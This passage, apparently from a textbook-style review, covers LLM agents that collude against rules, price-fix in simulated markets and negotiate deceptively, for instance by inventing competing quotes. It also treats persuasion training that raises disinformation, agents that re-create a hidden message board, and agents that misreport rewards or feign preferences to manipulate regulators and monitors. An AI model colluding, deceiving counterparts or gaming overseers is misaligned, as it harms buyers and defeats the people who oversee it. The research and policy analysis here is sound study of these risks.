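Deleting everything ended the collusion in every history, but deleting one part often didn't. When only the past chat was deleted, GPT-6-Luna stopped colluding and Gemini's rate fell to 45%, but DeepSeek's stayed at 100%. When only the agents' private reflections were deleted, the rates were 66% for GPT-6-Luna, 90% for Gemini and 100% for DeepSeek. An operator who deletes the chat but keeps the reflections may therefore end collusion in one model and leave another unchanged.

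In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna histories, Cahyono limited how far back the agents could remember after the reward had silently stopped. Agents with their full history colluded in 72% of the next ten episodes. Agents that remembered only the last five episodes colluded in 24% of the first five and in none of the next five, when their memory no longer included any rewarded episodes. If repetition alone sustained the behaviour, the recent unrewarded episodes should have been enough to continue it. In this model, the collusion apparently persisted because the agents' memory still included episodes in which accepting was rewarded.

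Another check supports the same conclusion. Cahyono took histories from before any collusion, in which the agents had mostly rejected, and changed the rule to allow a verdict based on a summary. Nearly all of the agents accepted immediately, so they were not simply repeating what they had done before.

### Replacing a partner or repairing the cause

Wiping only one agent's memory tests whether the behaviour depends on the pair or persists in each agent separately. With the reward off, the agent that kept its memory still accepted in 73% of its verdicts with GPT-6-Luna, 99% with DeepSeek and 56% with Gemini. The newcomer, whose memory had been wiped, never accepted, so the pair no longer colluded, but the experienced agent kept breaking the rule alone. Telling GPT-6-Luna about the replacement made no difference.

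With the reward on, the newcomer learned to accept too. Collusion returned within five episodes in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents started afresh. For Gemini, it returned in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs colluded again in every run under both conditions. When the newcomer came from a different developer, collusion still returned in 69 of 90 runs.

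Finally, Cahyono removed the cause of the collusion by letting complete logs through the channel, and planted faults in Bob's work. Alice accepted the faulty work in none of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, none of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. This suggests that these agents will read a full log when they get one and reject the work if the log reveals faults. It doesn't establish Cahyono's broader conclusion that removing the cause ends the collusion, because an agent still willing to accept good work based on a summary could also pass this test.

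The habit also did not extend to lying for a partner. An auditor asked GPT-6-Luna agents whether their partner had sent the complete log. A false "yes" would have protected the partner from a fine, but none of the colluding agents lied in 60 answers.

Cahyono selected pairs that had begun colluding within ten episodes, and pairs that took longer to start might stop more easily. In a smaller trial with database searches, announcing the end of the reward cut GPT-6-Luna's collusion to 1 of 25 episodes. In a trial with price-setting agents, replacing one seller in three markets where collusion had formed cut the number of periods with collusive prices from 30 of 30 to 9. But this was mainly because the new sellers opened near the price ceiling, above the monopoly price, and buyers gained nothing.

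### What business training left in Claude

Wiping an agent's memory doesn't change its weights, so the effects of training can persist. The system card that Anthropic published with Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 gives an example. The previous version, Opus 4.7, was trained in business skills and in resisting hostile agents. Anthropic found that this training had inadvertently contributed to dishonesty and other misconduct, and removed it for Opus 4.8.

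Claude Opus 4.8 was more honest than Opus 4.7 but a worse trader. Andon Labs found that it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers and accepted supplier prices about twice as high. It was also easier to hijack with instructions hidden in the material it reads, and the success rate of such attacks in one set of tests rose from 0.07% to 0.26%. *Claude Opus 4.8 The System Card*, a 2026 commentary, suggests that the same change may be responsible. If so, earlier training had taught suspicion of others and a willingness to deceive them as linked habits.

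Some of the lost skill may simply have come from the model's reasoning setting. Opus 4.8 did much better on Andon Labs' test with its reasoning effort set to "High" instead of "Max". Andon Labs suspects that at "Max" the model filled its context with reasoning, had to compress its memory more often, and so forgot more.

Removing the training did not end price-fixing. Andon Labs still saw cartels with Opus 4.8, although less often than with earlier models. In one run, Opus 4.8 agreed to coordinate and raised its main drink prices by about 34%. It also frequently threatened other sellers with a price war if they left an agreement. Anderson writes that the misconduct disappeared in Opus 4.8, which fits the lies about refunds and the use of supplies to control a competitor, but not the cartels. The system card reports that Andon Labs found no clear misconduct, but this refers to the single-seller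 test, where Opus 4.8 had no rivals to collude with.

The incentive in the game could have been enough to produce these cartels, without any leftover from training. Andon Labs judged the agents on their bank balance, and a price agreement that holds raises that balance. The reduction with Opus 4.8 is better evidence of a changed disposition, because the model faced much the same rules as its predecessors. But the rivals differed between contests, and Anthropic changed more than one thing between versions.

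Good conduct can also depend on incentives. When Opus 4.8 refused to collude, it seemed to do so to avoid a penalty. In one case it called the idea "risky and probably against the rules". The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused, saying that integrity mattered more than short-term gains. If those stated reasons are the real ones, a market that clearly had no penalties would change Opus 4.8's behaviour but not Sonnet 4.5's.

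The improvement also didn't last. Twelve days after its report on Opus 4.8, Andon Labs reported that Claude Fable 5 had returned to deceptive negotiation, such as telling a supplier about a cheaper competing quote that did not exist. According to TechRepublic, Claude Opus 5 invented such quotes too. Anthropic had said in May that it was working on training to restore business skills without the misconduct. These results don't show whether that training failed or something else in the newer models caused the lying to return.

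### Training models to win an audience

Commercial models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of competitive training. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested this effect in two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions, and 20 audience members simulated by GPT-4o mini chose the one they preferred. El and Zou then trained the model on the winning version and the reasoning that led to it. In a second method, which the table below covers, the model also learned to predict the audience members' thoughts.

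| Model and task | Wins against its untrained version | Problem measured | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales | 50.5% | Misrepresentation | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Llama, sales | 55.9% | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen, elections | 53.0% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Llama, elections | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Qwen, social media | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
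| Llama, social media | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour also increased in both models, leaving Llama's social media posts as the only exception among ten comparisons. Training did improve persuasion, and people preferred the trained Llama's pitch to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 cases.

The models were instructed to stay truthful, but training rewarded them only for winning. The simulated customers saw the two pitches but couldn't check them against the product description, so appealing falsehoods went unpenalized. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, although the description never mentioned the material. The model's weights were fixed by then, so the claim could earn it no further reward, but it still had the disposition that the earlier rewards had produced.

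The size of the effect varies more than El and Zou's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation was from about 23 to 27 pitches out of 1,024, which could easily be chance. Qwen's false social media posts rose from about 17 to 49, which is much less likely to be chance.

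With the simpler method, Qwen's misrepresentation rose by more than half, although its sales pitches won almost no more often than before. Perhaps further training of any kind makes a small model less factually accurate. Training a control model on randomly chosen pitches would show how much of the rise is due to competition.

### How a slightly better-paid type takes over

Selection can produce the same drift without training any agent. Suppose a large market starts with 99% of its selling agents paying valid refunds and 1% ignoring them. Ignoring refunds raises a seller's daily income by 5%, but unpaid refunds drive customers away from the whole market, so every seller's income would be 10% lower if all of them ignored refunds. Each month owners replace their agents, and the number of new copies of each type is proportional to the income that type earned. The ratio of refund-ignoring agents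 to honest ones then grows by 5% a month.

| Month | Share that ignore refunds | Income of an honest seller | Income of one that ignores refunds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | $100 | $105 |
| 50 | 10% | $99 | $104 |
| 100 | 57% | $94 | $99 |
| 150 | 94% | $91 | $95 |
| 200 | 99% | $90 | $95 |

The harmful type earns more than the honest one every month, but by the end nearly every seller earns less than the honest sellers did at the start. No agent changes its behaviour. The replicator equation describes continuous replacement of this kind, as well as how the two players in matching pennies learn.

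Something has to make the harmful type less successful, and *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) examines whether other agents could. In its model, a barley farm and a hops farm have to trade to make beer. Each farm then decides how much of its beer to send to people and how much to invest in expansion. When farms close, the remaining farms get the vacant land in proportion to what they invested, and each new farm copies its owner's rules. A farm that gives away half its beer invests half as much as a selfish one, so plain generosity dies out.

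Suppose generous farms refuse to trade with selfish ones. If 10% of farms are selfish, a selfish farm finds a willing partner 10% of the time and invests everything, for an average investment of 0.1. A generous farm finds a partner 90% of the time and invests half, for an average of 0.45, so the selfish farms shrink. Above a tipping point of one third selfish, the selfish farms grow instead. At 40%, for example, the average is 0.4 for selfish farms and 0.3 for generous ones.

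This protection can break down because a farm that shares its beer but trades with anyone is just as acceptable to the enforcers as another enforcer, so it loses nothing by dropping the boycott. If enough farms do this, selfish farms have plenty of partners again. Chassang proves that enforcers can resist any small invasion if they also refuse to trade with farms that don't enforce the same rule.

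However, enforcers that can resist one small invasion can still lose control if new selfish farms keep appearing. In a population of ten where generous farms give away half, Chassang's formulas imply that a single selfish farm takes over an enforcer population about once in 38 attempts, while a single enforcer takes over a selfish population once in 19,683. If rare changes from one type to the other are equally likely in each direction, enforcers control the population about 0.2% of the time, and even less in a larger population.

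Chassang also ran the game with 100 farms managed by GPT-6-Luna, each following a short list of written principles. The figures are averages over ten runs of 100 rounds.

| Principles at the start | Beer sent to people | Share of all beer | Trades that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share half | 2,371 | 14% | 99% |
| Share half and trade only with sharers | 3,412 | 22% | 92% |
| Also require partners to be this selective | 3,472 | 27% | 76% |

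The strictest rule kept farms generous the longest, but it blocked so many trades that people received hardly any extra beer. By the last twenty rounds, the share sent to people had dropped to about 6% under all three sets of principles. Farms were still rejecting many trades in those rounds, continuing a boycott meant to protect generosity that had mostly disappeared.

Generosity declined both through selection and because the agents revised their own principles after each round. They could keep only ten, and useful notes about seeds tended to displace the commitment to share. The simulation therefore can't show how quickly selection alone would have eliminated generosity.

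Chassang's remedy is a *pragmatic* enforcer, which shares its beer, and boycotts others, only when its own type is a large enough majority. In the model, this type survives repeated invasion if the thresholds are suitable. In a simulation, it kept farms generous for longer than the other rules did. However, people get nothing from it whenever it is outnumbered. All of these rules also depend on farms being able to read one another's principles before trading, which companies might not allow.

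### When people decide which agents survive

In *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026), the environment does the enforcing. Every copy of an agent faces the same choice between finishing a task and following a rule of conduct. In each generation the environment rewards one of the two, and only the copies that chose it reproduce. For example, it might reward finishing the task in 80% of generations and following the rule in the other 20%, with each successful copy leaving two descendants.

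| Copies that choose the task | Chance that a copy succeeds | Long-run growth per generation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 80% | 68% | 21% |
| 95% | 77% | 5% |
| 100% | 80% | Extinction, after five generations on average |

An individual copy does best by always choosing the task, but if every copy does this, the first generation that rewards conduct eliminates the whole group. The group grows fastest when it chooses each option as often as that option is rewarded. This holds only if all the copies succeed or fail together, as they might if a scandal led every customer to drop a model. If each customer judged its own copy separately, always choosing the task would be the most successful strategy.

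An automated test that scores only task completion always rewards agents for finishing the task, however they behave. Selecting agents by their scores therefore favours those that will fail when their conduct also matters.

Brennan and colleagues also study an agent that learns by counting how often each action has been rewarded. Suppose it starts as if each action had been rewarded once. After 18 rewards for good conduct, it chooses the task 5% of the time. If it then enters a test that rewards only the task, it chooses the task, and so breaks the rule, 34% of the time after nine rounds and 50% after 18. An agent with 98 earlier rewards for good conduct needs 98 rounds to reach 50%. Longer experience therefore slows the reversal but doesn't prevent early violations. An agent that remembers only the last 20 rounds loses this protection, because 20 rounds of testing replace everything in its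 memory.

In Cahyono's experiment, a short memory corrected the agents' behavior because they had learned to break a rule, and memory preserves whatever behavior the earlier environment rewarded. A developer can instead prohibit an action outright. Later experience cannot undo the prohibition, even if it was a mistake.

People can also select for the wrong trait while trying to remove bad agents. Anderson argues that any process that culls groups of misbehaving agents will favour those with the most persistent goals. OpenAI once cleared a hidden message board without realising what it was, and its agents eventually set it up again.

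### Telling a habit from an incentive

A good first step in explaining an agent's behavior is to measure its deviation gain, which is how much more it could earn by acting differently, after accounting for any later punishment. If the gain is large, the agent's current payoffs don't explain what it is doing. The Gemini sellers that stayed at a price of 3.00 in Lee's markets are an example. They may have acted out of habit or a false belief, or they may never have tried a lower price, and the deviation gain alone isn't enough to tell which.

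An observer learns even less from a deviation gain of zero. Two vending agents that charge $1.52 might have worked out that neither can gain by changing its price, or they might charge $1.52 out of habit. Watching them longer under the same conditions won't show which explanation is right. To find out, the observer has to change something that would affect an incentive and a habit differently.

| Change | If the behaviour stops | If it continues |
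|---|---|---|
| Announce that the reward has ended | The reward was sustaining it | Memory or weights carry it, or the agent doesn't believe the announcement |
| Replace the rival with one that can't retaliate | Fear of the rival's response was sustaining it | The agent brings it to any partner |
| Wipe the memory and end the reward | Memory or the reward was sustaining it | The weights carry it |
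| Keep the memory and payoffs but change the model | The old weights were needed | The record or the payoffs are enough |

When Cahyono wiped the memories of both DeepSeek agents but left the reward on, they colluded in 79% of the next five episodes. When Cahyono also turned the reward off, the same wipe reduced collusion to zero. The reward had therefore taught the wiped agents to collude again. The first test alone could have suggested that the habit was stored in the weights.

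These tests examine one agent at a time, so they would miss selection. In the refund example, the share of harmful agents rose from 1% to 57% between month 0 and month 100, but each type of agent would get the same test results in both months. To detect selection, an observer needs to record which agents owners keep and copy, as well as what each agent does.

Some dispositions stay hidden until conditions change. When pragmatic enforcers are a small minority, they act exactly as selfish farms do, trading with everyone and sending no beer to people, and they earn the same payoffs. An observer could tell the two types apart only by reading their principles or by placing each type among a large majority of its own kind.

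## Changing the incentives while agents adapt

An agent that defects because defecting earns more than cooperating should stop once defecting earns less. The simplest way to change this is a fixed fine. Suppose each agent in the earlier prisoner's dilemma loses 2.5 whenever it defects. Against a cooperator, defecting now earns 2.5 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 from cooperating. Against a defector, it earns −1.5 instead of 1, which is less than the 0 from cooperating.

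Suppose the payoff for defecting alone now rises from 5 to 7, perhaps because demand has grown. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 4.5 after the fine, so it is worthwhile again. Cooperating is still better against a defector, which makes the game a version of chicken.

To see how large the fine has to be, call the payoff for defecting alone T, for mutual cooperation R, for mutual defection P and for cooperating alone S. If an inspector catches each defection with probability q and charges a fine f, cooperating is better whatever the other agent does when

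qf > T − R and qf > P − S

The right-hand sides are the agent's two incentives to defect. If the inspector catches every defection, the fine must exceed 2 at first and 4 after the change. The fine after the change must exceed 8 if the inspector catches only half of all defections.

If a designer sets the fine at 100 and never adjusts it, and the inspector also fines cooperators by mistake 5% of the time, a cooperator loses 5 a round on average. That is more than the 3 it earns, so it would do better to leave. The rise to 7 also makes the goal less clear, because a lone defection now produces a total of 7, more than the 6 from mutual cooperation.

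### A planner that looks one learning step ahead

In *Adaptive Mechanism Design*, Baumann, Graepel and Shawe-Taylor (2018) had a planner adjust the rewards automatically. The planner watches two learning agents and adds to or subtracts from their rewards, aiming for the highest total payoff, not counting its own adjustments. The adjustments affect that total only by changing what the agents learn to do, so the planner calculates what the total will be after each agent's next learning step and sets the adjustments to raise it. LOLA agents make the same kind of calculation to raise their own payoffs.

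Suppose the planner pays a bonus b for each act of cooperation. If agent i cooperates with probability xᵢ and learns with step size ηᵢ, it expects a bonus of Bᵢ = bxᵢ. The planner then changes b in proportion to

Σᵢ ηᵢ · (∂²Bᵢ/∂b∂xᵢ) · (∂V/∂xᵢ)

where V is the total payoff. The middle factor is how much a higher bonus adds to the agent's incentive to cooperate, which is 1 here. The last factor is how much the two agents gain between them when agent i cooperates more. In the original prisoner's dilemma it is 2.5 if both cooperate a quarter of the time, so the planner raises the bonus.

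The bonus the planner needs also depends on how often the agents already cooperate. An agent's incentive to defect is 1 + y, where y is the probability that its partner cooperates. A bonus of 1.3 is therefore enough when y is 0.25, but the planner needs almost 2 when y is close to 1.

In the experiments, the planner first rewarded cooperation and later switched to punishing defection. Both bonuses and fines counted as costs to the planner, so it was cheaper to target whichever action was rare. When agents cooperate 25% of the time, a bonus of 2 for cooperating costs 0.50 per agent per round, and a fine of 2 for defecting costs 1.50. At 99% cooperation, the bonus costs 1.98 and the fine costs 0.02.

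The table shows how often both agents cooperated after 4,000 episodes, and again 4,000 episodes after the planner stopped.

| Game | No planner | With planner | After the planner stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag hunt | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

Mutual cooperation is already an equilibrium in the stag hunt, so the planner only had to lead the agents to it. In the other two games, once the planner stops intervening, an agent gains by defecting.

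The planner that produced these figures knew the agents' strategies and expected payoffs exactly. When it had to estimate payoffs from sampled play, mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell to 61.3% and average payments rose from 0.77 to 3.31 a round. Baumann and colleagues note that agents may have reasons to hide their inner workings. The planner would then have to infer their strategies from their actions, which the experiments did not test. The planner normally pays the agents, but mutual cooperation still reached 91.4% when the planner could only move rewards from one agent to the other.

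### Finding the smallest payment that works

Helou (2026), in *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, analyses a planner that starts without knowing what the agent wants. Suppose a delivery agent earns 0.9 from a fast, polluting route and 0.5 from a clean detour, while the city gets 0.1 from the first and 0.8 from the second. The smallest payment that makes action a worthwhile in situation s is

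τ(s, a) = max Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a)

where Q is the agent's expected total reward from an action and the maximum covers all the actions a′ open to it. This is the agent's deviation gain from a. For the detour it is 0.4.

The city can find this number by trial. It offers 0.5 for a batch of trips, and the agent takes the detour. It then offers 0.25, and the agent mostly refuses, so the next offer is 0.375. Each batch halves the remaining range. In the second phase, the city pays its estimate and learns which actions are best for it after payments. The detour leaves the city with 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4, compared with 0.1 for the fast route. This gain of 0.3 equals the rise in the two parties' total, from 1.0 to 1.3, so a city that maximizes only its own net reward still picks the action that is best overall.

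Helou proves that the average shortfall from the best possible total shrinks to zero if the agent has low regret and every situation comes up often enough. The accompanying simulation compares one fixed subsidy for a less polluting action with no payment, so it doesn't test this method. The subsidy cut pollution and raised the total.

Whether a planner can eventually stop paying depends on the game. In a stag hunt where both hunters get 4 for the stag, both get 1 for hare, and a lone stag hunter gets 0 while its partner gets 3, a planner can promise 1.5 to anyone who hunts the stag alone. Each hunter then does better by hunting the stag, whatever the other does, and once both hunt it the planner pays nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, a planner that can't impose fines must give each cooperator at least 2 in every round, because defecting is worth 5 whenever the partner cooperates.

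A planner who steers agents with promised payments can't cap the total in advance. *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium* (2023) shows that with a total budget of 10 times the largest original payoff, agents with low regret can play a worse equilibrium in all but 120 rounds, however long the game lasts. In many games, the average payment per round can still shrink to zero as the game goes on, but *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players* (2025) gives a game in which it can't.

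*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the vanishing-payment result to a mediator that doesn't know the agents' payoffs and sees only the outcome of each round. The mediator must know the rules of the game and be able to recommend actions. The bound on average payments shrinks slowly, roughly like T^(−1/8) after T rounds, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred million times as many rounds.

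### Agents that reward one another

Agents can also reward each other without a planner. In LIO, a method Yang and colleagues published in 2020, each agent learns how much to reward the others for their actions. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* that LIO agents cooperated well in a prisoner's dilemma but did worse once the researchers multiplied all the payoffs, because the rewards they had learned to give were no longer the right size.

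A fixed reward, like a fixed fine, can become too small when the payoffs change. In the MATE method, agents exchange tokens of value x, which support cooperation if x is at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3. A token worth 1 is enough when T is 5, but it must be worth at least 1.33 when T is 7.

Altmann and colleagues propose DRIVE, which calculates the transfer from the agents' own rewards:

1. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected sends its latest reward to its neighbours.
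2. Each neighbour subtracts that number from its own recent average and sends back the difference.
3. The first agent adds the lowest reply to its reward. A neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest reply it has sent.

Suppose one agent keeps defecting against a cooperator. It reports 5, and the partner, whose average is 0, replies with −5. The defector ends up with 0 and the partner with 5, so they have swapped payoffs. Cooperating now earns 3 against a cooperator, where defecting earns 0, and 5 against a defector, where defecting earns 1. If T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, rises to 7, the agents swap 7 and 0 without anyone having to adjust anything.

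The swap is complete only after repeated exploitation. If an agent defects once after nine rounds of mutual cooperation, its partner's average is still 2.7. The reply of −2.3 leaves the defector with 2.7, only slightly less than the 3 it would have had from cooperating, so occasional defection is barely penalized.

DRIVE kept agents cooperating in tests where the rewards grew steadily, decayed or changed in sudden steps. It faltered briefly when the rewards came close to zero. Cooperation under MATE collapsed in most of these tests, although MATE had matched DRIVE when the rewards were constant.

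DRIVE needs no central authority, but agents must report their rewards honestly. Suppose two agents cooperate and one falsely reports an average reward of −2 instead of 3. Its reply is −5, which cuts its partner's reward from 3 to −2 and raises its own to 8. Because only the lowest reply counts, one liar can do this in a group of any size. A developer that trains all the agents can prevent this, but competing companies would have a reason to lie if the transfers were in real money.

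Peer rewards also encourage cooperation whether it helps or harms outsiders. If one of two vending machines using DRIVE cut its price from $2.15, the swap would leave it with $0 and give the other machine the $64, so keeping to the agreed floor would become each seller's best choice.

### Contracts between agents

Agents that can sign binding contracts can set their own penalty for defecting. Suppose both agree that a defector pays its partner 2.5. If only one defects, each ends up with 2.5. If both defect, the payments cancel and each still gets 1. Each agent therefore does better by cooperating, whatever its partner does. The transfer must satisfy the same two conditions as a fine, but the money stays with the agents. If T might change, the contract can set the transfer at 0.5 more than whatever the defector gained by defecting.

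Both agents have a reason to sign, since they get 3 each with the contract and 1 each without it. An agent that can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer could demand a signing fee of almost 2, which would leave its partner barely better off than under mutual defection.

A contract requires someone who can observe the action and force a payment. Enforcement is easy if an agent promises to leave a file unchanged, but hard if it promises to make a reasonable effort. Agents can exploit this difficulty by following the wording of a promise while defeating its purpose. In larger groups, an agent may also refuse to sign and then benefit from the restraint of the agents that signed.

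In most work with learning agents, a principal uses a contract to pay others for results. Helou, Ivanov and colleagues (2024) developed a method in which the principal and the agents take turns improving their strategies. Extensions of the method to several agents reduced the conflict in the coin game described earlier.

### Written bans and enforcement in simulated markets

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compares telling agents not to collude with penalising them for it. Two firms run by language models repeatedly chose how much of each of two products to make. They could collude by dividing the market, each taking one product for itself. The researchers ran 90 games with no rule against collusion, 90 with a written ban in the prompts and 90 with penalties for it.

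Under enforcement, a simple program checked for signs of market division, such as one firm dominating a product. It first issued a warning, then fines of 35%, 75% and 100% of the round's profit, and finally a suspension. Firms could earn credits that lowered their fines by returning to competitive behaviour. The researchers graded each game from 0 (no sign of collusion) to 4 (severe collusion).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforcement |
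|---|---|---|---|
| Average grade | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Share graded 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Share graded 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban had a small effect on average, but the effect varied between models. Grok-4 Fast's grade fell from 3.20 to 2.40, while GPT-5 Mini's rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Enforcement reduced the grade in all six pairings of models.

It did so by punishing firms often rather than deterring them from the start. The program issued 427 fines, almost five per game, and took some action in 81 of the 90 games. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues give the condition for deterrence as pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the chance of a sanction, S is its cost and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. A percentage fine rises automatically with profit, but its deterrent effect still depends on detection. If colluding raises a firm's profit from $1,000 to $1,300 a round, a 35% fine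 in every round leaves $845. A fine in every other round leaves $1,072.50 on average, which is still more than $1,000, so the firm keeps colluding.

Two features of the design make the result less certain. The enforcement program and the grades used the same signs of collusion, so firms could have improved their grades by staying just under the thresholds. Firms under enforcement also received a notice every round with their status and advice on how to recover. A fourth group that received these notices but no fines would have shown how much the fines mattered.

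*Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested remedies in the two-firm pricing market that Fish and colleagues used. Both sellers ran on DeepSeek-V3.1 with the prompt that had led to high prices. The index in the table is 0 at the competitive price and 1 at the monopoly price.

| Remedy | Average price | Index | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
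| Warning in the prompt | 1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller with random prices | 1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

The damages grew with the amount and duration of the overcharge, and so did the chance of detection. The economist Joseph Harrington had shown in 2005 that a fine doesn't affect which price is most profitable if a cartel expects the same fine whatever it charges. A cartel that stays in business may as well charge the full monopoly price. Damages that grow with the overcharge make each further price increase more expensive.

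Garra's sellers saw only their reduced profits, not the formula, and their notes contain no clear sign that they suspected a regulator. The experiment therefore shows that models respond to lower payoffs even without an explanation. A real company would know that it had been fined and might look for ways to avoid detection.

The random seller lowered prices most, to below 1.38, the competitive level for a market with such a seller. But adding one is a substantial intervention, since someone has to supply its goods. Part of its effect is also ordinary competition, because it takes customers from the other two sellers. The ranking of the remedies is only suggestive, since it rests on seven runs per condition and a single model.

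### Platform rules that reward price cuts

An online marketplace can change incentives by choosing which sellers its customers see, without fining anyone. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (2023), by Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, studies such rules. The two-firm market shows how one works and why a simple version may fail.

Without the rule, as calculated earlier, holding the monopoly price is worthwhile if δ, the weight a firm puts on the next period's profit, is at least 0.39. Suppose the platform shows customers only the cheaper seller. The best price cut then earns 0.55 instead of 0.41, which makes cheating more tempting. But retaliation is also harsher, because competing for the whole display pushes both sellers' profits almost to zero. These two effects offset each other, so the minimum δ is still 0.39.

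The rule works better if a rival can't retaliate at once. Suppose a seller that cuts its price keeps the whole display for k periods, as long as it doesn't raise the price again. If C is the profit from colluding (0.34) and D the profit from the best cut (0.55), holding the monopoly price is worthwhile only if

δᵏ ≥ 1 − C/D

With k = 2 the minimum δ rises to 0.62, and with k = 10 it rises to 0.91.

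The platform can apply the rule using only sellers' prices, without knowing their costs. The rule partly hurts customers, because they have fewer products to choose from, and a platform that earns a percentage of sales may not want low prices. Sellers can evade the rule by advertising a low price and adding fees later. They can also take turns being the cheapest. The seller on display would charge about 1.80 and earn 0.55, so each seller would average 0.28 a period, more than the 0.22 each earned by competing without the rule.

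### What competition law reaches

Competition law can penalise collusion in real markets, but mainly when firms have made an agreement, as the vending agents did by email. Firms do not break the Sherman Act merely by watching one another and charging the same high price, which lawyers call *parallel conduct*, even though buyers pay just as much as they would under an agreement.

Much of the litigation concerns cases in between, where competitors use the same pricing software. Morrison Foerster's *Quarterly Cartel Catch-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of the third quarter, reports that the US Department of Justice fully applies established Sherman Act principles to conduct that uses new technology. In its case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, the department reached a proposed settlement with another large landlord. A federal court also allowed a group of states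 to continue their claims against RealPage and three landlords.

According to Morrison Foerster, Daniel Glad, a senior official in the department's antitrust division, advised companies to know what data go into their pricing tools and where the outputs go. The advice is sensible because a shared tool can pass information between competitors that never communicate, but it does little about independent language models that need only public prices to coordinate.

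Some new laws address a different problem. Law360's *NYC Becomes 2nd City To Ban Data-Driven Pricing* reports that the New York City Council approved a ban on using personal data to charge customers different prices for the same product. Two sellers that both charge every customer $2.15 would comply with the ban.

The legal distinction between agreement and parallel conduct also affects companies' incentives. A company can reduce its legal risk by training its agents never to email competitors, but the agents may still learn to keep prices high without communicating.

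### The regulator as one more player

If a regulator bases future penalties on agents' current behaviour, the agents have an incentive to change that behaviour. An agent that accounts for this can steer the regulator, much as an opponent-shaping agent steers another agent's learning. The regulator then can't treat the agent's behaviour as evidence of the agent's objective.

An agent can easily exploit the city that pays for clean detours. Suppose the agent would accept 0.4 but pretends to need 0.8. It refuses the city's first offer of 0.5, which costs it 0.1 on each of 100 trips, or 10 in total. It also refuses 0.75, an offer the city would never have made to an honest agent. The city then offers 0.875, and the agent gains 47.5 over the next 100 trips. Helou's theorem excludes such an agent by assuming low regret, which means that an agent can't keep refusing offers that would benefit it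 immediately.

*Learning under Bounded Manipulation for Quadratic Incentive Design* (Güçlü, Bose and Başar, 2026) calculates how much damage such an agent can do. A leader estimates a follower's private preferences from its actions and sets incentives accordingly. The follower knows the leader's learning method and has a limited budget for departing from its immediate best response. With no budget, the leader's total loss grows like the logarithm of the number of rounds, so it doubles between 1,000 rounds and a million. If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the loss does too, and no learning method in a broad class can avoid this.

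This happens because a follower can imitate one with slightly different preferences, and the better the leader distinguishes the two types, the more reliably it rewards the imitator. But the leader doesn't always lose. In one example, its learning method was biased, and a small amount of manipulation happened to correct the bias.

One reply is that pretending requires people to act against their own preferences. *The Limits of Manipulation within Personalized Incentive Policies* (Araldo, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) studies a regulator that offers larger subsidies to people who are harder to persuade, for example to take a train instead of driving. In earlier work, people could report a false profile. In this model the regulator infers the profile from past choices, so a commuter who likes trains must keep driving to look like someone who doesn't. The possible gain from manipulation has an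 upper limit, which falls as profiles become harder for the regulator to tell apart. A regulator that learns less accurately can therefore be harder to fool, but it will also give more people the wrong subsidy.

This is compatible with Güçlü and colleagues' result that the harm depends on how much the follower is willing to spend. But Araldo and colleagues assume that a person picks one false profile and keeps it. A software agent could switch between profiles, or test several at once through separate accounts.

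The principal can also respond more slowly. In *Learning to Lead* (2025), it updates its rules only at the start of each block of rounds, so an agent has to wait for any benefit from misleading it. If an agent values each round at 90% of the one before, a reward 50 rounds away is worth about half a percent of an immediate one. Patient companies would be harder to deter this way. A slow regulator would also leave the fine at 2.5 for some time after the payoff for defecting rises to 7.

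The regulator can avoid part of this trade-off by announcing a formula in advance. A percentage fine or damages based on the overcharge will change with the market, but an agent can't change the formula by pretending to be something else, though it can still hide the overcharge. Where the formula needs an estimate of what agents want, the regulator can use data from the whole market, which one small seller can barely affect. A developer whose agents run thousands of sellers might affect the data a lot, especially if every copy independently adopts the same pretence.
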